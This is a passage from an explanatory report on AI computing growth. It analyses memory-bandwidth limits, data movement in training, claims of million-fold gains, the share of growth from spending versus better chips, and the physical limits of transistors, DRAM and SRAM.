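The gain is a thousand-fold whether the new chip serves one user or 281 at once. A batch of 281 was just large enough to keep the B200 fully busy, but it would leave 99.9% of the new chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To get the full million-fold gain, the new chip would have to serve 281,000 users at once.

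Developers would probably use such a chip for larger models instead. At 57 tokens per second for one user, the unbalanced chip could run a model a thousand times larger, with 70 trillion weights, if its memory were big enough. The balanced one could run a model a million times larger.

Training and prompt reading are affected less, because they multiply large blocks of numbers and reuse each number many times. A chip that holds two blocks of b rows by b columns can do 2b³ operations on those 2b² numbers, or b operations per number. Larger blocks therefore need less bandwidth per operation. But the on-chip storage they need grows with the square of b, so a thousand times more reuse takes a million times more storage. The SRAM beside a processor grew about 500-fold from the Pentium Pro to Blackwell, which is enough for only about 22 times more reuse.

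### Data movement in large training runs

Developers train large models on thousands of chips, both for speed and because the models long ago outgrew the memory of a single chip. Gholami and colleagues found that the number of weights in the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years from 2018 to 2022, while the memory of a GPU only doubled every two years. The chips have to exchange results as they work, and the links between chips are slower than each chip's own memory. A B200 exchanges up to 1.8 terabytes per second with other chips in its group, so it must do about 1,250 operations per byte exchanged to stay busy. Over an 800-gigabit data-centre port, it would have to do 22,500.

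Splitting the same work among more chips makes this harder. One can picture multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) as a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose faces are the data. If eight chips each take a smaller cube of half the width, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but needs a quarter of the data, so the data per operation doubles. With a thousand chips, it is ten times as high as with one chip.

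Developers can avoid some of this by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different set of training examples. The groups then only need to combine their results once per training step. This works well until each step uses a great many examples. Beyond that, adding more hardly reduces the number of steps the model needs, and those steps have to happen one after another.

At that stage latency sets a limit that more bandwidth can't remove. In each step, data has to pass through the layers in order, then back again. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each pass through a layer requires a 10-microsecond exchange between chips. A step then takes at least 2 milliseconds, so the developer can run at most about 4 billion steps in three months, however many chips it buys.

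Epoch AI modelled these limits in 2024 for training runs lasting three months. It estimated that data movement would begin to leave chips noticeably idle in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above about 10^31 FLOP, a run would be infeasible even if developers let most of the hardware sit idle. A million-fold increase over the largest run of 2024 would pass both limits. But faster links would raise the first limit, and larger batches or models with fewer but wider layers could raise both. Developers could also train for longer than three months.

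### Ways around the gap

Engineers have had thirty years' warning of the memory wall and have found many ways to soften it. Stacked memory raises the bandwidth itself, and batching gets more work out of each byte. Other methods reduce the number of bytes:

- **Shorter weights.** Storing the 70 billion weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces them from 140 gigabytes to 35. The limit for one user on a B200 rises from 57 tokens per second to 229. As Patel and Singh point out, this change in software is worth as much as the whole increase in bandwidth from the A100 to the B200.
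- **Smaller caches.** GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would need 19.3 gigabytes of key-value cache for a 4,000-token conversation. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights needs 1.3, mainly because its designers let groups of the model's components share stored results. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the stored results as well, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design.
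- **Guessing ahead.** A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the guesses are good, the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens.
- **Recalculating.** During training, a chip can discard intermediate results and work them out again when it needs them. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory needed for these results up to five-fold for 20% more arithmetic.

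The last two methods do extra arithmetic to move less data. If computing power grows faster than bandwidth, some of the surplus is therefore still useful, even for tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

Designers can also change the hardware. Groq's chips keep the model in SRAM, and each has a memory bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second. They can generate about 300 tokens per second for each user of a 70-billion-weight model, roughly ten times as many as an H100. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so running the model this way takes about 576 chips in nine racks, according to Patel and Singh. They also describe an optical link from the American company Lightmatter that carries 114 terabits per second in total, about eight times as much as a Blackwell chip's links. Lightmatter and some of its competitors set out to compute with light, but have so far found a better market for using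 it to move data.

Some data centres now read prompts on one set of chips and write answers on another, because the first job needs arithmetic and the second needs bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, will need even more varied hardware. The amount of arithmetic they need relative to memory varies widely between tasks such as chatting and operating a computer.

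These workarounds have kept AI progress from slowing to the pace of DRAM's improvement, and engineers may find more. But several can't be repeated many times. Gholami and colleagues report, for example, that storing weights in fewer than 4 bits is already difficult.

### Why AI capacity recently grew faster than arithmetic

Over the past year, the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. Their capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their peak speed on 8-bit numbers had grown 2.6-fold.

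Li measured agent capacity with an index he introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. Total capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak computing speed.

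On this index a GB300, the newer type of Blackwell chip, can do eight times as much as an H200, though its memory bandwidth is only 1.7 times as high. The rest of the gain probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and faster links, which let up to 72 chips work as one. In the earlier example, 72 separate B200s would each hold a full copy of the 70-billion-weight model and have room for 40 conversations, or about 2,900 in all. If they were linked and shared a single copy, they would have room for more than 10,000.

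Tests on real systems are consistent with this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed per megawatt. Nvidia reports that its system of 72 GB300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as systems from its previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia chose this comparison, and newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, which may explain part of the gain.

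The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked the index against the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Much of the growth came from companies buying more chips. A forum post, *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, cites an Epoch AI chart in which the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grew 4.1-fold a year, while the bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips has grown only about 30% a year since 2016. More chips let a company serve more users, but they do much less to speed up steps that must happen in order.

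Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. By Epoch AI's model, the next switch, from the GB300 to Rubin, will raise capacity per GPU only about 2.2-fold.

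## How much of AI's computing growth comes from better chips?

About a quarter of the growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, comes from chips that do more for each dollar. Developers got the rest by paying for more chips and longer training runs. Mostly because of this extra spending, training compute for leading language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, far above the 58.5% a year that the million-fold forecast requires.

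### Huang's million-fold in ten years

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a faster version of Son's claim. Since 2022 he has repeatedly said that computing for AI improved a million-fold in ten years, and he expects it to do so again. That is about four-fold a year, or a doubling every six months, while Son's forecast needs only a hundred-fold per decade. Huang gives the same hundred-fold as the most that Moore's law could deliver in a decade "in its best days", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*. (Doubling every two years gives only 32-fold. A hundred-fold matches House's rate for chip performance.)

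Huang's million-fold claims refer to different things. In March 2022 he credited the gain to Nvidia's type of computing "at data center scale and combined with machine learning", as BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022) reports. That gain includes extra chips and better algorithms as well as faster chips. On an earnings call in February 2023, he said Nvidia had "made large language model processing a million times faster". He credited new processors, systems, links, software and AI models, and hoped for another million-fold gain in the next ten years. PC Gamer remarked that it isn't clear how anyone would measure this.

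In June 2025 Huang said AI had advanced "1 million times" in the previous 10 years, but he didn't say whether he meant hardware or software, according to Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*. In March 2026 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Nvidia had "scaled up computing by a million times in the last 10 years" (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

The machines in these comparisons have also grown. In a keynote video on March 16, 2026, Nvidia claimed "40 million times more compute in just ten years" (transcript, NVIDIA 2026). The claim compares the DGX-1 of 2016, one computer with eight GPUs and a peak of 170 trillion FLOP/s, with the whole Vera Rubin platform, which combines several kinds of rack. One Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has a peak of 3.6 quintillion FLOP/s, about 21,000 times that of the DGX-1. Reaching 40 million times the DGX-1's peak would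 take about 1,900 of these racks, so Nvidia must have counted many racks together or included other kinds of gain.

"One GPU is now rack scale", Huang told investors in a conversation published by Citadel Securities (2025). He said it weighs two tons and costs about $3 million, while the first DGX-1 computers cost $300,000 each.

Single chips have improved far less than a million-fold. Dally's figure of a thousand-fold gain per chip in about a decade would leave another factor of 1,000 to come from something other than better chips. By Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for the number of bits in each number, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much, which leaves a factor of 5,000. Tom's Hardware repeats an Nvidia figure of 20,000-fold for the B200 over the P100, but the speeds it gives (20,000 trillion and 19 trillion operations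 per second) differ only about a thousand-fold, even when 4-bit operations are counted as equal to 16-bit ones.

Huang has also used the million-fold figure for demand. In the March 2026 keynote he estimated that the computing needed for AI's work had risen 10,000-fold in two years and usage 100-fold, which makes a million. By May, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), he put the first factor at 1,000, which makes 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown much less, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or eleven-fold in two years. Either most of the demand went unmet or Huang's estimates are far too high.

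He has sometimes been more cautious. In a November 2024 interview, he expected computing performance to double or triple each year for the next decade, according to the investor site Longport. That would be a 1,000-fold to 59,000-fold increase over the decade.

### The factors in a training run

The computing that goes into training a model is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × length of the run

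Chips achieve well below 100% of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Better software can raise that share. Huang said in the keynote that new software had raised the output of some systems from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 without changing the hardware. Those systems were running models rather than training them, but better software can speed up training in the same way. In both cases, the gains stop once the chips are fully busy.

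Better algorithms can also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Training compute doesn't measure that gain, although Huang's million-fold figure seems to include it.

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chip count for Llama comes from Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, and the length of its training run follows from the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported. Epoch AI puts GPT-3's run at two weeks. The GPT-3 chip count of 10,000 is an assumption, based on the size of the supercomputer Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

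| Factor | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 16,384 | 1.6 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 125 trillion | 990 trillion | 7.9 |
| Share of peak achieved | 20% | 35% | 1.75 |
| Length of the run | 14 days | 78 days | 5.6 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 127 |

Faster chips were the largest factor here, and the number of chips hardly mattered, but the next step up was different. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama. In 2025 xAI had a supercomputer with 200,000 chips of the same Nvidia generation that Meta had used, twelve times as many. If xAI used all of them and achieved the same share of the chips' peak speed, the run took about 83 days, hardly longer than Meta's. On those assumptions, nearly all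 of the thirteen-fold growth came from adding chips.

Two comparisons with such different results show why it is better to look at many models. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018. Because the factors multiply, one has to use logarithms to divide the growth between them:

share of growth = log(growth of one factor) / sum of the logs for all factors

If a hundred-fold gain consists of two ten-fold gains, for example, each accounts for half.

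| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 38% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 31% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 25% |
| Share of peak achieved | 1.1-fold | 7% |

These multiply to about 4.0-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2-fold for the same models. The figure for the share of peak is the least reliable, because only 22 models had data for it. The number of chips matters more among the largest models. Leaving out the share of peak, it accounts for 40% of growth among the ten largest and 48% among the five largest.

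### Why runs will stop getting longer

Longer training runs have supplied almost a third of the growth, but they have a natural limit. If a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and can't change hardware or methods during the run, starting earlier gives the run more time but means using older hardware and methods.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about three-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. A run of L years then achieves an amount proportional to

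L / 4.05^L

This is highest when L = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). A run of eighteen months would achieve about 30% less than one of 8.6 months, because it would start with much worse hardware and methods.

Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects them to reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training compute would otherwise grow five-fold a year, it would grow about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop lengthening. Developers could make up the difference by paying to add chips faster. The share of peak performance that chips achieve can't exceed 100%, so it can rise less than three-fold from Llama's 35%.

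### Better chips and bigger budgets

Price-performance measures the contribution of better hardware after accounting for the higher prices of new chips. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The last column compounds them over ten years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5-fold | 10 million |
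| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 280,000 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 54 |

Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5-fold) by the growth in price-performance (1.49-fold) gives an expected 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured five-fold. Price-performance accounts for log(1.49) / log(5), or 25%, of the measured growth, and spending for about three quarters. These shares are uncertain because the growth rates cover different periods, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance puts its share between 19% and 31%.

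Sales of AI chips lead to the same answer. In Epoch AI's data, spending on them rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew 40-fold, with a quarter of that growth coming from better performance per dollar.

The next table extends the calculation to other measures. For the last two rows, electrical power stands in for spending.

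| What grew | Growth per year | Share from more money or power | Share from better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5-fold | 75% | 25% |
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 56% | 44% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, since 2019 | 2.5-fold | 70% | 30% |
| Largest AI data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 70% | 30% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024–2025 | 4-fold | 79% | 21% |

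In the supercomputer row, better hardware supplies only 30% of the growth when the higher price of newer chips is counted as spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so better chips would supply half of the growth if price were ignored. But the cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips, because newer chips were more expensive.

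Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data-centre site has doubled every seven months. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about four-fold each year.

Better hardware's share is largest in the row for recent chip sales, mainly because sales growth has slowed. The computing power sold per quarter grew roughly six-fold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Extra chips can still account for most of the growth over short periods. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power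 of the chips shipped doubled, so the increase in their number accounted for 72% of the growth.

Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of spending, according to Epoch AI. That comes to 2.7 million-fold in ten years, so Huang is right about the past if he means the amount of computing in large training runs. But Nvidia's customers paid for most of that increase, since the GB300 is only 37 times as cost-effective as the P100.

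### How one training run can outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown five-fold a year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown half as fast. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales because each of the largest runs uses a small part of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, the chips sold in 2025 had roughly the peak computing power of 15 million H100s. The 200,000 chips available for Grok 4 come to a little over 1% of that.

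A developer can take a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. If training runs stop getting longer and both growth rates continue, the share doubles every year, and after six or seven years one run would need as many chips as the world sells in a year. Long before then, developers would have to compete with each other and with their own customers for chips.

The total stock of AI chips has grown faster than new sales because it was small at first. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the stock will approach that rate. Li's figures show that the stock's growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

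### Why total memory bandwidth grew four-fold a year

The HBM on AI chips sold since 2022 has a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI. This total is growing 4.1-fold a year, against about 30% for the bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips, because it also depends on how many chips companies buy:

total bandwidth = chips sold × bandwidth per chip

According to Epoch AI's shipment data, Nvidia sold about 221,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2022, nearly all of them A100s with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each. In the same quarter two years later, it sold about 1.07 million H100s, H200s and H20s, which averaged about 3.8 terabytes per second each. The number of chips sold rose 4.8-fold and the average bandwidth per chip rose 1.9-fold, so the total bandwidth sold per quarter rose nine-fold.

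The 4.1-fold rate is higher than that, partly because it measures a running total that excludes chips sold before 2022, so the total starts near zero and grows very quickly at first. Epoch AI also had to estimate how many of the Hopper chips were H200s, which have faster memory than H100s, because Nvidia reports their sales together. The mix noticeably affects the total. Several chips also come in versions with different bandwidths, but this matters less. Allowing for this gives a 90% interval of 4.0 to 4.5-fold growth a year.

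Chip improvements of 30% a year account for about a fifth of the growth in total bandwidth, and the rest comes from selling more chips. Until recently, AI companies could get more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by taking it from other users. But AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM made in 2025, so almost all further growth has to come from making more HBM.

### What growth through spending means for the forecast

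Increased spending has already put AI far ahead of the million-fold forecast. Since 2020, training compute for the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold. That would take twenty years at 58.5% a year, the rate needed for a million-fold increase in thirty years.

This doesn't confirm Son's 2010 figures, which were for a single chip, a single device and a single connection. But if the question is how much computing AI developers will have, their spending counts too. To reach a million-fold in thirty years, spending and price-performance together have to grow 1.585-fold a year:

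growth in spending × growth in price-performance = 1.585

For AI's total computing power to grow a million-fold in thirty years, spending has to grow only 6% a year after inflation if price-performance keeps growing 49% a year. If price-performance grows 36% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, spending has to grow 17%. At 21%, the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs from 2015 to 2022, spending has to grow 31% a year, which would multiply it about 3,300-fold over the thirty years. A million-fold increase in total computing power is therefore much easier to reach than a million-fold improvement in price-performance, provided that hardware keeps improving quickly.

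If training costs kept growing at their present pace of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about $28 trillion in ten years. Spending growth has to slow well before then, though the present pace could continue for several more years. A ten-fold larger budget buys as much extra computing as about six years of price-performance growth at 49% a year, but repeating that gain takes another ten-fold increase.

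Huang once argued that better chips would hold spending down. In February 2024, reports said that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Huang replied that computers would get faster and "therefore the total amount that you need is not as much", according to Data Center Dynamics. He cited the million-fold improvement in support, Tom's Hardware reports. So far, however, cheaper computing has led developers to buy more of it. Two years after his reply, Huang expected at least $1 trillion in orders for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips through 2027.

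If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. At 49% a year, the five-fold gain that developers now get in one year would take four years.

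## Which physical limits stand in the way?

Engineers can probably make present transistor technology about 200 times more energy-efficient, far short of a million-fold. Memory cells and single optical fibres are even closer to their limits, and the speed of light prevents long-distance delays from getting much shorter. A million-fold increase in total computing power, memory and communication capacity is still physically possible, but it would take vastly more hardware or a technology that nobody yet makes at scale.

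| Quantity | What sets the limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area on a flat chip | Size of a transistor | 10 to 370-fold |
| Operations per joule, present transistors | Voltage and wires | about 200-fold (50 to 1,000) |
| Operations per joule, any circuit that erases bits | Landauer's bound | about 5 million-fold |
| SRAM per area | Matching of transistors | about 1.3-fold on current roadmaps |
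| DRAM per area | Size of the capacitor | about 6-fold with stacked cells |
| Capacity of one fibre core | Noise and distortion | about 8-fold |
| Latency over long distances | Speed of light | about 1.5-fold |

### How small transistors can get

Names such as "3-nanometre process" no longer describe any real dimension. Neighbouring transistor gates on such a process are 48 nanometres apart, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study for Epoch AI by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips.) The 2022 industry roadmap cited there projected that this distance would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would allow about 1.6 times as many transistors on a chip.

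Transistors could physically shrink further than the roadmap projects. Ho and colleagues estimate that the smallest possible transistor is between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. If designers could pack gates that closely in both directions, a flat chip would hold between 10 and 370 times as many as it does now.

Son's forecast of 3 quadrillion transistors by 2040 is impossible on a flat chip of ordinary size. On the 814 square millimetres of an H100, each transistor would have 0.27 square nanometres, a square about half a nanometre wide, which is roughly the width of one repeating unit of silicon's crystal. At the H100's actual density, 3 quadrillion transistors would fill 37,500 layers, each the size of an H100.

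Recent gains from new chipmaking processes have been small. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about 15% more onto a chip with its 2-nanometre process than with the previous one, according to LaPedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. The 2-nanometre process also offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists a further density gain of 7% to 10% for a process planned for the second half of 2026. At 15% per generation, density takes five generations to double.

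### Voltage, leakage and heat

The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to the square of its voltage, which has hardly fallen since Dennard scaling ended. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, changing the current ten-fold takes 60 millivolts. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, at which a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Such a small difference would make reliable logic extremely hard to build. Estimates of the practical minimum range from about 0.2 volts, which would cut switching energy about 12-fold, to about 0.5 volts, which would only halve it.

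Leakage is a smaller problem than it was in the 2000s. Chip makers now shape transistors as upright fins with the gate wrapped around them, which gives the gate much better control over the current. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors could leak 520 watts in total, while fin-shaped ones could leak as little as a hundredth of a watt.

All the energy a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave through its surface. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as a B200, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). At the same efficiency, a chip a million times as fast would draw about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient, it would still draw 10 megawatts, so a million-fold speedup needs a much larger efficiency gain than that.

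### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Plenio and Vitelli, in *The physics of forgetting*, explain the bound with a box that contains a single gas molecule:

1. A partition divides the box in half. The molecule stands for 0 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right.
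2. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is in the left half. The bit is now 0 whatever it was before.
3. A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V. Halving the volume at constant temperature therefore takes work equal to the integral of kT/V from V/2 to V, which is kT ln 2.
4. The molecule's energy depends only on its temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

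At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this gives

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The box is one example of a general argument from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit takes the memory from two equally likely states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound, the minimum average heat released by erasing a bit, with a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching rapidly between two spots held the bead at one spot or the other, which made it a one-bit memory. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the spots, dragged the bead to one side by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred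 times for each setting. The average heat fell towards the bound as they erased the bit more slowly, but did not fall below it.

Some physicists dispute how general the Landauer bound is. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews the objections, which include claims that quantum entanglement can break the bound and a scheme that erases information using angular momentum instead of energy. None of these ideas is close to being used in a practical chip.

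Today's chips use millions of times more energy than Landauer's bound requires. Nvidia specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can do 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second. That is about 7 × 10^-14 joules per operation, or 25 million times the bound for one bit. A 16-bit operation takes about 6 × 10^-13 joules. Both figures include the power for cooling and networking.

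An operation erases more than one bit, however. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Rubin uses about five million times the energy needed to erase 10 bits for each operation, so a million-fold improvement would still leave it at about five times the minimum.

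A circuit made of ordinary transistors could not achieve it, though, because random thermal motion would often flip a bit stored with so little energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs at least 3 × 10^-20 joules, ten times Landauer's bound, and that even a very simple 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. With those figures, a chip could do about 80,000 times as many operations per joule as Rubin, not counting the energy for the wires.

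### Epoch AI's estimate for present transistors

Wires probably use more of a chip's energy than transistors do, because every signal has to charge the wire it travels along. Ho and colleagues therefore add the two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 200 picofarads per metre, which barely changed between 2007 and 2022. An H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire to 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's bound. For their estimate of the limit, Ho and colleagues assume that the capacitance could fall by up to ten-fold, the wire length to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, and the voltage to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

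Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The middle estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the length of the numbers. Their range of 50 to 1,000-fold covers about one standard deviation either way, so under their model there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it. The most favourable wire values are probably too generous, since they put the energy for charging a wire slightly below Landauer's bound for a single bit.

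The estimate is from 2023, and Forethought still used it in 2025. Newer chips have used little of the remaining room for improvement. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin does only about 25% to 60% more operations per joule than the H100. On 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't support, Sharma puts Rubin at about 18 trillion operations per joule, which leaves a gap of about 260-fold.

AI chips become about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a 50-fold gain would take twelve years, a 200-fold gain sixteen and a 1,000-fold gain twenty-one. Sustaining the rate for thirty years would require a 24,000-fold gain.

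Sharma estimates that the brain does between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, so even a 200-fold improvement, Epoch AI's limit, would bring chips near the top of that range. The comparison is very rough, because estimates of the brain's operations differ a hundred-fold and an operation in the brain may not be equivalent to one on a chip.

### Why DRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking

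The capacitor in a DRAM cell must hold enough charge for the chip to detect. Its capacitance is proportional to the area of its plates divided by the thickness of the insulator between them. When the cell shrinks, manufacturers must make the capacitor taller or the insulator thinner to keep the same capacitance. A taller capacitor requires etching a deeper, narrower hole, while a thinner insulator leaks more charge.

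DRAM makers have little room left to thin the insulator in each memory cell's capacitor or to lower its capacitance. Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* reports that the insulator is already down to 6 or 7 nanometres and that capacitance has fallen below 10 femtofarads per cell. Manufacturers want to keep capacitance above 6 or 7 femtofarads. Each new generation now shrinks the cell's dimensions by less than 10%. The newest mass-produced generation measures about 11.3 nanometres, and *NOVA* (2026) finds that its cells are close to the limits of the current design.

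Manufacturers can still fit more memory cells on a chip by making them smaller, but this now hardly reduces the cost per cell. *The Future of Memory* (2025) attributes this to the cost of etching the capacitors and of making transistors that leak very little.

The next step is to stand the transistor upright beneath the capacitor, which shrinks a cell from 6 F² to 4 F², where F is the smallest feature size. Samsung made a working chip with this design in March 2026 and plans mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die* (2026). The design should fit 30% to 50% more cells into the same area. But manufacturers can make this change only once, because each cell sits where two wires cross, and the wires and the spaces beside them take up at least 4 F² in a single layer.

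### What stacking can add

After that, manufacturers plan to build DRAM upwards. Samsung intends to switch to 3D DRAM after three generations of upright cells. SK Hynix, a Korean rival, included both designs in a roadmap for the next thirty years, which it announced in a June 2025 press release (reposted by Chen, 2025). DIGITIMES warns that cost could be an obstacle to 3D DRAM.

*System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a memory chip with its cells stacked in layers. With 137 layers of silicon transistors, or 87 layers of transistors made from a metal oxide, the chip would store about six times as much per square millimetre as recent flat DRAM. The minimum time between opening two rows would halve, and reads and writes would use 60% less energy. Capacity grows much less than the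 number of layers because the cells lie on their side and take up far more area. If capacity kept growing in proportion to the layers, a million-fold increase would need about 14 million of them. At 50 nanometres each, the stack would be about 70 centimetres high.

Optimists point to flash memory, which has already moved to stacked layers. *Stratum* (2025) argues that 3D DRAM can follow because its manufacturing steps are similar, and that factories have already used those steps to build more than 400 layers. But the latest flash products have 276 to 332 layers, according to TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps*. The comparison with flash is a good reason to expect capacity to grow several-fold, but each doubling requires adding as many layers as the chip already has.

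The wiring also takes up room. Each layer needs its own connection, so the edges of the layers form a staircase, with a step exposed for each wire. *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (2026) describes a design that moves half of the staircase to the back of the wafer, which increases density by more than 20%.

High-bandwidth memory stacks finished DRAM chips, which saves space but doesn't make the cells cheaper. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) predicts that the stacks, now up to 16 chips high, will stop growing at about 20 because of cost and complexity.

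### Why SRAM has stalled

An SRAM cell stores its bit in a loop whose two halves must balance each other, rather than in a capacitor. At today's sizes, a difference of a few atoms makes one half noticeably stronger, and the cell may lose its bit. *The Future of Memory* explains that ordinary logic tolerates such differences better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1.

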